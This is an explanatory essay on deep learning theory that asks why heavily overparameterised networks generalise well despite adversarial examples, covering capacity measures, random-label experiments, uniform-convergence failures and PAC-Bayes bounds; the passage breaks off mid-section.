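# Why deep networks generalise despite adversarial sensitivity

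## The two observations and what an explanation must do

A deep neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the name of the object it shows. The prediction depends on the network's weights, the numbers that scale the signals passing from one layer to the next. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the predictions match the known correct answers for a collection of examples. The purpose of training is to make the network predict correctly on new inputs, and success at this is called generalisation.

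Deep networks generalise well, and researchers still do not agree on why. This success is hard to reconcile with the fact that a carefully chosen change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a network that is almost always correct name the wrong object.

### The quantities involved

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the standard set-up with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Part of the collection serves as the training set $S$, which contains $m$ pairs, each an image $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ scores each prediction against the label; the simplest gives 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A learning algorithm takes a training set and returns a function $f$. For deep networks, the algorithm is usually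 stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a few examples and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss on those examples. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions a given network can compute as its weights vary.

The training error of $f$ is its average loss on $S$. Its expected error is its average loss over the distribution $P$ from which the examples come. The generalisation gap is the difference:

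$$\text{gap} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i),y_i)$$

A network with no training errors and an expected error of 5% has a gap of 5 percentage points. A network that guesses at random has a gap near zero, because it does about equally badly on training images and new ones, so a small gap does not guarantee good predictions. Here, good generalisation means both a small gap and a low training error.

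All of this assumes that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same distribution $P$. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but not one at stake in the puzzle. Because $P$ is unknown, people use a test set of examples kept out of training to estimate the expected error.

The gap arises mainly because the learning algorithm chooses $f$ for doing well on $S$, so the training error tends to be lower than the expected error. If $f$ were fixed before anyone looked at the data, the gap would be small, because the training error would be an average over $m$ independent draws, and such averages settle near the expected value. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, identify this dependence of the function on the data as the main difficulty, and most theories of generalisation are ways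 of getting round it.

### More weights than examples

The traditional worry in statistics is overfitting, in which a model with enough parameters can match the accidents of its training data and then predict badly on new data. This problem ought to be severe for deep networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), for example, deals with networks that have millions of weights and at least ten times fewer training examples.

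An early and fairly small network already shows the pattern. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The network has about 199,000 weights (784 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 × 10), more than three per training image. It made no errors on the training images and got 1.54% of the test images wrong. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, Kawaguchi and colleagues report a test error of 3.52% for a far larger network of standard design.

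Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term "benign interpolation" for this combination of a perfect fit to the training data and good prediction on new data. They still described it as unexplained in August 2026.

### Small changes that defeat the network

The paper that reports the 1.54% also introduced adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that a model misclassifies them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows a typical example, in which a network correctly classifies a picture of a panda but classifies a second picture that looks the same as a wombat.

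Szegedy and colleagues found their examples by optimisation. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical routine that minimises a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the label $l$. The method found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label photographs of assorted objects as ostriches with changes averaging 0.0065 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale.

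Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced the 200-unit digit network's accuracy on its training images from 100% to zero. Random noise with a strength of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in that network, and noise at 0.3, more than four times the size of the adversarial changes, caused an error rate of only 4.3%. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits under noise so heavy that a person can hardly read them, about half of which were still classified correctly. The network's errors therefore depend far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

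The changes also affected networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then took adversarial images made for a network trained on one half and tested them on a network trained on the other. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, against about 2% of unaltered images. When they scaled the changes up to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. So part of the weakness comes from the data or the method, not from the particular training examples.

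A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and then moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

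$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the change to the image. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the error rate of a maxout network, a popular design at the time, rose from 0.94% to 89.4%, and the network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

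These figures are historical and come from networks without any defence. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the 89.4% to 17.9% by mixing adversarial examples into the training of a larger maxout network. The weakness of ordinarily trained networks is what matters for the theory of generalisation.

### Why the two seem to conflict

If inputs close to one another always receive similar losses, a network that fits its training images will also do well on new images from the same source. A new image will usually be close to some training image, so its loss will be close to the loss on that image, which training has reduced to almost zero. Xu and Mannor turned this reasoning into a theorem in 2012, defining two examples as close if they fall in the same cell of a fixed partition of the space of examples.

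For ordinarily trained networks the supposition is false, even near the training images. Szegedy and colleagues measured the 0.065 distance from the training images themselves, on which the network made no mistakes. If low loss on new images depends on their closeness to old ones, it's hard to see how these networks generalise. *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms* (Zahavy, Kang and colleagues, 2016) starts from this contradiction.

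Szegedy and colleagues also noticed the problem. They suggested that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that they never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They offered this only as a possibility and said they didn't understand it deeply. The comparison can't be quite literal. A network's output scores vary continuously with the input, so any input that it clearly misclassifies is surrounded by a small region that it also misclassifies, whereas the rational numbers have zero total length. Adversarial inputs could still be extremely improbable, though, because a region can have some volume and almost no probability.

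### Sufficient is not necessary

Kawaguchi and colleagues criticise the logic. Theorists had linked a small gap to small capacity, stability, robustness and flat minima. A hypothesis class has small capacity if it can fit few different labellings of a data set. Stability means that replacing one training example barely changes what the algorithm returns, and robustness means that the loss varies little between nearby inputs. A network sits at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely change the loss. The theorems behind these links have the form "p implies q", where p is the property and q is a small gap. If p is false, such a theorem implies nothing about q, so a network may have enormous capacity, or be fragile, and still have a small gap.

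However, a hypothesis class is guaranteed a small gap for every possible distribution only if its capacity is finite. That guarantee must cover even the worst distribution, and photographs of frogs and trucks need not follow such a distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise note that successful generalisation is possible without a guarantee.

To show that none of the properties is necessary, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a look-up algorithm. They fix a distribution and one data set $S$, and choose a function $f^*$ whose gap on that pair is arbitrarily small. The algorithm returns $f^*$ if it receives $S$. For any other data set, even $S$ with a single image replaced, it returns a function $f_1$ whose losses are very different from those of $f^*$ and vary sharply between neighbouring inputs. The algorithm is therefore extremely unstable. It also isn't robust, because Xu and Mannor's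 definition covers all data sets, not just $S$. Yet it generalises well on $S$. A similar construction shows that low capacity and flat minima aren't necessary either. The function class can be large enough to memorise any data, and $f^*$ can be at a sharp minimum, but an algorithm that picks $f^*$ still generalises well on $S$.

More generally, the gap depends only on the distribution, the data set and the learned function. Its formula does not include the hypothesis class or what the algorithm would have done with other data, so a trained network has the same gap whether we treat it as a member of a class of ten functions or of an infinite class.

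I̶t is a correct argument, but it doesn't reach quite as far as it seems to.

In the look-up example, the wild function is $f_1$, which the algorithm never returns on $S$. Adversarial sensitivity is different because it belongs to the trained network itself, so the fact that the gap depends only on the distribution, the data and the function doesn't resolve the apparent conflict with generalisation. Logic resolves it, because "p implies q" leaves open whether q holds when p is false. In a better example of this than the look-up algorithm, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which has one weight per pixel and no hidden layers, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% under the fast gradient sign attack. Classical theory comfortably handles a model this small, and the model predicts well despite being easy to fool, so fragility alone can't be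 a sign that a model will fail on new data.

There is therefore no paradox, but the original question remains almost entirely unanswered. The look-up algorithm works only because $f^*$ is built into it, and stochastic gradient descent has no access to $f^*$.

Kawaguchi and colleagues' theorem on linear models shows that small weights are not necessary for a good test score. If a linear model has so many weights that the training and test inputs together don't determine them all, one can move the weights in some direction without changing any prediction on either set. Moving from the true weights in that direction gives weights that are arbitrarily large and arbitrarily far from the true ones, but still have perfect training and test scores. By the same algebra, if some test input is not a linear combination of the training inputs, there are also directions that leave every training prediction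 unchanged but ruin the test predictions. Good and bad solutions can therefore both fit the training data perfectly, and an explanation must account for why training ends at the good ones.

Zahavy and colleagues argue that deep learning is robust in the relevant sense if one averages over the networks a randomised algorithm can produce.

### Four tests

What would count as an explanation, then? Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, drew up seven requirements for a theory that predicts the error of deep networks. Two of them, cheap computation and formal proof, bear more on how usable or certain a result is than on whether it explains anything. The rest, together with the open problems that Kawaguchi and colleagues pose, come down to four tests:

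1. It gives a non-vacuous number.
2. It separates real labels from random ones.
3. It follows changes in the data and in the training.
4. It identifies a cause and not just a correlate.

An error bound is vacuous if it is no better than what is already known, such as "at most 150%" when error cannot exceed 100%. Avoiding this is a low standard, and classical bounds fall far short of it. According to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, 72 units in the first layer of an MNIST network are enough to make the standard capacity bounds vacuous.

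The test with random labels comes from an experiment in which standard networks fitted random labels about as perfectly as real ones. Random labels give the network nothing to learn, so the gap between training and test accuracy is huge. The number of weights and everything else that depends only on the network's design are the same in both cases, so no such quantity can explain the difference by itself.

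The third test is whether the predicted error rises and falls with the real error. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that a network will typically have a higher error on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and a higher one still with corrupted labels. Error also falls as the training set grows, and it varies with the architecture and the optimisation method. Some published bounds rise with more training data while the measured error drops. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes it a fundamental requirement that a bound shrink as the training set grows, even if the bound is numerically large, and reports that no known bound meets all of the paper's criteria.

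A bound can pass all three of these tests without explaining why a network generalises. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove such a bound from held-out data. It shows that a network's expected error is probably not much higher than its error rate on 10,000 images that played no part in training. The margin is under 8 percentage points even if someone chose the network from a trillion candidates, so the bound is non-vacuous. It would separate real from random labels, since a ten-class network trained on random labels would get about 90% of held-out images wrong, and the held-out error would likewise reflect any change in the data or the training. But the bound holds whatever the network's capacity, stability or robustness, and it measures the error without explaining why it is low.

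An explanation must identify a cause, because a measure can correlate with the gap without influencing it. For example, if lowering the learning rate increases both the gap and the measure, the two will move together across many trained networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe two attempts to go beyond correlation. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures and used conditional independence to look for causal links. A year later, Dziugaite and colleagues argued that good average performance can hide outright failures, and asked how badly each measure predicts the gap under the least favourable change to the experiment.

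## Hypothesis capacity: how much a network could fit

The oldest explanation of good generalisation is that the learner had few functions to choose from. If one of only a few functions matches thousands of examples, the match is unlikely to be luck. Theorists call this range of choice capacity, and usually measure it by VC dimension or Rademacher complexity.

### Measuring capacity

For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that give every input one of two labels, the growth function $\Pi_{\mathcal{H}}(m)$ is the largest number of different labellings that functions in the class can produce on a single list of $m$ inputs. It can't exceed $2^m$. A class shatters a list if it can produce all $2^m$ labellings of it, and the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the length of the longest list that the class can shatter.

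Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of judging mangoes good or bad by their colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a simple classifier is a straight line across it. Straight lines can divide three mangoes into good and bad in all eight possible ways, provided the three don't lie in a row. No set of four can be divided in all sixteen ways. For example, if the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore 3.

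Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match coin tosses. Toss a fair coin for each input, write the results as $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, and look for the function in the class whose $\pm 1$ outputs agree best with them. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over all possible tosses:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(\mathcal{H}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

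A class with a single function scores 0, because that function matches half the tosses on average, and a class that shatters the inputs scores 1. Unlike the VC dimension, this score depends on the particular inputs.

### From capacity to a bound on the gap

Uniform convergence means that the training error on $S$ is close to the expected error for every function in the class at once. The two errors are therefore close for whichever function the algorithm picks, even though its choice depends on $S$.

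Write $\mathrm{err}_S(f)$ for the training error and $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ for the expected error. For one function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that they differ by more than $\epsilon$ to $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. For $N$ functions, the chance that any of them strays this far is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that chance to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $N$ functions satisfy

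$$\big|\mathrm{err}_P(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Choice is cheap, since only the logarithm of $N$ appears. But a network's weights vary continuously, which makes $N$ infinite.

The standard solution is to imagine a second sample $S'$ of the same size from the same distribution. The expected error of $f$ is the average of its error on $S'$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f}\big(\mathrm{err}_P(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\sup_{f}\big(\mathrm{err}_{S'}(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\big)$$

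The right-hand side is at least as large because there we can choose $f$ after seeing $S'$. Swapping the $i$-th example of $S$ with the $i$-th example of $S'$ does not change the average, since both come from the same distribution. If we decide each swap by a coin flip $\sigma_i$, the difference in errors becomes a sum of losses with random signs. Splitting this sum into the terms from $S$ and the terms from $S'$ shows that the right-hand side is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

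With labels $y=\pm 1$, the loss on an example is $(1-yf(x))/2$. The losses therefore have half the Rademacher complexity of the functions, and the factor of two cancels. Finally, replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most $1/m$, so the largest gap is rarely far from its average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(\mathcal{H})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

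VC dimension enters through the number of labellings. However many functions the class has, they produce at most $\Pi_{\mathcal{H}}(m)$ labellings of the training inputs, and by a result known as Massart's lemma the best of $N$ labellings matches the coin tosses to a degree of at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$ on average. Once $m$ reaches the VC dimension $d$, Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings to $(em/d)^d$, which grows far more slowly than $2^m$. Together they give

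$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S(\mathcal{H})\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(em/d)}{m}}$$

For straight lines and 10,000 mangoes, the formulas limit the gap between training error and true error to less than 12 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of mangoes. This guarantee depends on having many more examples than the VC dimension. If the class shatters the training inputs, the Rademacher complexity is 1, so the bound on the error exceeds 100%.

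### The capacity of ReLU networks

Most modern networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max\{0,x\}$. For networks of such units with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension $d(W,L)$ satisfies

$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\; d(W,L)\;\le\; C\,WL\log W$$

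for some constants $c$ and $C$. Depth matters as well as size. In networks of units that output only 0 or 1, by contrast, the VC dimension grows as $W\log W$ at any depth.

The lower bound comes from a network that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues designed by hand to store labels as the binary digits of its weights. The first layer uses the input to select one weight, and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time until they reach the one that the input specifies. A single weight can hold many labels this way, and additional layers can extract more of them. The VC dimension takes this construction into account even though gradient descent is unlikely to find anything like it.

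A simpler construction makes the bound useless for ordinary image classifiers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+p$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $p$ numbers each. The network uses $p$ weights to project all inputs onto a line and has one hidden unit per input, with its threshold just below that input's projected point. Each point along the line activates one more unit than the point before, so the output weights can be set in order to give every point its required value. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the construction needs 102,352 weights, and the smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained had over a million.

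### Fitting random labels

Even if a network could fit any labels, training might not find the weights to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label with a random one and training standard networks without changing the settings.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small version of Google's image classifier Inception, a small AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks that connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. Inception was tested with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. The regularisation was random cropping of the images, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), or both. The perceptrons and the Inception without batch normalisation had only weight decay.

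| Network | Weights | Real labels, test accuracy without regularisation | Real labels, best test accuracy with regularisation | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 89.31% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 83.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 81.22% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
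| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 53.35% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 50.39% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All five networks fitted the real labels perfectly when trained without regularisation. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to fit them sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because random images resemble one another less than photographs of the same kind of object do.

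Zhang and colleagues also replaced each label with a random class with probability $p$. The networks still reached zero training error at every $p$, while the test error rose steadily with $p$ towards 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. The networks had learned the pattern that remained in the labels and memorised the labels that did not fit it.

ImageNet is much harder to fit, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network without regularisation reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy on random labels. On the real labels, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy. Weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) together raised the test accuracy to 77.84%, while augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%.

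Regularisation raises test accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points, but the network without it still classifies most test images correctly, while a random guess is right once in a thousand. Regularisation does not prevent memorisation either, as the ImageNet network with weight decay and dropout still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels for CIFAR-10.

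The experiment measures Rademacher complexity almost directly. Rademacher complexity is how well the best function in the class can match random labels, and training finds a function that matches them almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but they expect the same behaviour with two, which puts the complexity at about 1, its maximum. The upper bound on the expected error is then the training error plus 100%.

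A generalisation bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples is the same for real and random labels. The Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points on random labels, so no proof can bring such a bound below 90 points, even for real labels, where the gap was 14 points.

### Counting only the functions that training reaches

Counting every function a network can compute may be the wrong way to measure its capacity, because gradient descent reaches only some of them. If it reaches simpler functions when the labels are real, a bound could take account of that. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured simplicity by the size of the weights relative to the confidence of the predictions.

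Their measure of confidence is the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Margins alone are uninformative, since doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction. To correct for this, they used the spectral norm $s_i$ of each layer's weight matrix $A_i$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. The full measure, called spectral complexity, is

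$$R_A \;=\; s_1 s_2\cdots s_L\,\Big[(b_1/s_1)^{2/3}+\cdots+(b_L/s_L)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}$$

The number $b_i$ measures how far the weights of layer $i$ lie from a reference matrix chosen before training, often simply zero. To compute it, one takes the length of the vector of weights entering each unit, measured from the reference, and adds these lengths up. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

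$$\mathrm{err}_P(f)\;\le\;\big(\text{share of training examples with margin at most }\gamma\big)+\tilde{O}\Big(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R_A}{\gamma\, m}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the width of the widest layer, and $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. $\|X\|_2$ grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so the main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ if the norms and margins stay fixed. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound.

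The proof still counts functions, but only up to a certain precision. If two networks give almost the same outputs on the training inputs and the margins are wide, one can stand in for the other. Few stand-ins are needed to cover all networks with small norms, and the number needed bounds the Rademacher complexity.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet without regularisation on real and random labels. The product of spectral norms was much larger for random labels and closely tracked the generalisation gap. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The normalised margins were widest for MNIST, narrower for CIFAR-10 and narrower again for random labels. This is progress on the random-label test. However, the normalised margins for CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of images into 100 classes, looked just like those for CIFAR-10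 with random labels, even though CIFAR-100 has real labels that a network can learn from.

The bound also gets worse when a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose a change of length $r$ flips the label of a training image classified with margin $\gamma$. The output must then change by at least $\gamma/(2r)$ per unit of input. The product of spectral norms is at least this large, so adversarial examples close to the training images raise the bound. The bound therefore depends on a network's worst directions as if they mattered for ordinary test images. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky ask whether an average over the data could replace this worst case.

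### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how generalisation bounds change with the training set size $m$, using MNIST and five-layer networks 1,024 units wide. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar PAC-Bayes bound both grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. So doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter but raised both bounds by at least 60%.

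The result depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as $m^{-0.23}$, though the error still fell faster, as $m^{-0.44}$. With one very wide hidden layer, the bounds barely changed. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, going from large to small batches raised the bounds about a hundredfold while the test error dropped slightly.

Nagarajan and Kolter examined whether the norm could be improved by measuring weights from a better reference point than their starting values. They trained from the same start on two separate draws of data, and the distance between the two sets of final weights also grew with $m$. No single reference point is therefore close to all the networks that training produces.

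### A classifier that fails on a copy of its training set

Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether any choice of function class could give a useful bound. They defined the tightest possible version of uniform convergence, in which one may discard an unlikely fraction $\delta$ of all training sets and keep only the functions that the algorithm returns on the rest. The bound is the largest difference between expected error and training error across all pairings of the remaining functions and training sets. They constructed a linear classifier for which even this bound is vacuous.

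Each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The first part carries the label: $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm 1$ and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The second part is noise, made up of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32. $D$ is much larger than the number of examples. The classifier computes $f(x)=w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$ and predicts the sign. Its weights start at zero, and one gradient step on the training set gives

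$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,x_2^{(i)}$$

On a new input, the first part contributes $2mu\cdot 2yu=4y$, which has the correct sign. The noise contributes $w_2\cdot x_2$, which is typically about $32\sqrt{m/D}$ in size. It is this small because, in so many dimensions, new noise is nearly perpendicular to old noise. If $D$ is large enough, the noise almost never outweighs the 4, so the test error is tiny.

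For a training input, $w_2$ already includes that input's noise in the term $y_i x_2^{(i)}$. This term contributes about $32y_i$, bringing the total to about $36y_i$, so the prediction is also correct. Reversing only the noise in this input changes the total to about $4y_i-32y_i=-28y_i$, which makes the prediction wrong. The same happens for every training input, so the classifier misclassifies all of $S'$, the copy of its training set with the noise reversed.

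Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as probable a training set as $S$, and the troublesome sets cannot all be discarded. Discarding a fraction $\delta$ of at most a quarter leaves at least a 50% chance that a random $S$ and its altered copy both remain. Some classifier learned from a remaining set therefore has an expected error near zero but misclassifies every example in another remaining set. If the true gap is at most $\epsilon$, the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least $1-\epsilon$.

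Reversing the noise in this example moves an input by about 11 units, more than the typical distance of 8 between two unrelated inputs. But Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure much nearer to the training points in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. It was trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set size $m$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and gave it the label of that sphere. The network misclassified all of these points.

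In this example, the network's learned boundary between the two spheres bulges around each training point. Two random points on the spheres are about 1.4 apart, so a new point almost never lands in a bulge and the test error stays low. Uniform convergence still fails, because an equally likely training set could consist entirely of points inside the bulges. Errors close to the training data can therefore ruin a capacity bound without harming predictions, the combination that seemed paradoxical in deep networks. Real image classifiers differ from this example because they also have adversarial examples close to their test images, whereas here the boundary near most new points runs between the spheres, as it should.

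The failure is proved for the linear model, while the sphere result rests on measurements of trained networks. Both concern two-sided bounds, which limit how far expected error can be above or below training error. The argument wouldn't apply to a one-sided bound, but existing techniques don't supply one, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

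All of this is consistent with the classical theorem that a guarantee for every distribution requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still be unable to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution.

### Bounding a stand-in

Setting $w_2$ to zero in the linear example leaves a classifier with very few weights, low test error and a good capacity bound. Nagarajan and Kolter mention this and object that the bound is for a different classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, make a method out of the substitution. They accept that uniform convergence can fail for the learned function $f$, and split its gap with the help of a surrogate $Q$, a related function or a random mixture of functions:

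$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_P(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_P(f)-\mathrm{err}_P(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_P(Q)-\mathrm{err}_S(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_S(Q)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)]$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term, the surrogate's own gap. Other arguments must show that $f$ and $Q$ have similar errors.

Their clearest example uses strings of $2d$ bits. The learned classifier gets a string wrong only if it is the exact opposite of a training string, with every bit flipped, and is not itself in the training set. After training on $m$ strings, its expected error is at most $m/2^{2d}$, which is less than one in a billion for 1,000 strings of 40 bits. But it almost always gets the full set of opposites wrong, so uniform convergence fails just as it did for the linear classifier.

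Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by discarding the first $k$ bits of every training string and redrawing them at random for each new prediction. This leaves the average expected error unchanged and adds almost nothing to the training error. The surrogate misclassifies an opposite only if the redrawn bits match the discarded ones, which has a probability of about $2^{-k}$. Uniform convergence then works for the surrogates, and discarding 20 of the 40 bits gives a bound of 0.7% on the original classifier's generalisation gap.

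The same idea applies to linear regression with more weights than examples, where the surrogate is the solution the algorithm would have found if the labels had contained no noise.

This is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence can't help in such cases. It is incomplete as an explanation of deep learning, because someone still has to find the right surrogate, and both examples have a structure that makes one easy to see. Negrea and colleagues also warn that a bad choice makes the argument circular. A surrogate that ignores the data has no gap to explain, but comparing it with $f$ is then as hard as the original problem. They don't construct a surrogate for a trained image classifier.

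Opinion of the classical bounds hasn't changed much since. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that a uniform convergence bound can be valid but numerically loose for interpolating models. Sterkenburg and colleagues go further and call bounds based on the function class vacuous for modern networks. They observe that researchers now look for an explanation in the simplicity of the individual trained network rather than that of the class it came from.

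## Preference among networks that fit: simplicity, flatness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Capacity bounds give the same guarantee for every function in a class, so the most erratic functions a network could compute weaken the guarantee for all the others. The alternative is to rank the functions before seeing any data and give stronger guarantees for those that rank higher. The guarantee can then be strong even if the class is huge, provided training ends at a high-ranking function.

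The earlier bound for $N$ functions needs only a small change. It allows a total chance of failure $\delta$ and divides it equally, $\delta/N$ to each function. Suppose we divide it unequally instead and give each function $f$ the share $q(f)\,\delta$, where the numbers $q(f)$ add up to 1. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

$$\big|\mathrm{err}_P(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{q(f)}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

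When all shares are equal, this bound is the same as the earlier one, but it also covers infinite classes. A function with a share of one in a thousand has the same guarantee as it would in a class of a thousand functions.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A network's weights vary continuously, so we can't give every exact setting a positive share. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") avoid this problem by covering a spread of networks instead of a single one. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state a standard version. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $Q$ over networks satisfies

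$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(f)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{err}_S(f)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

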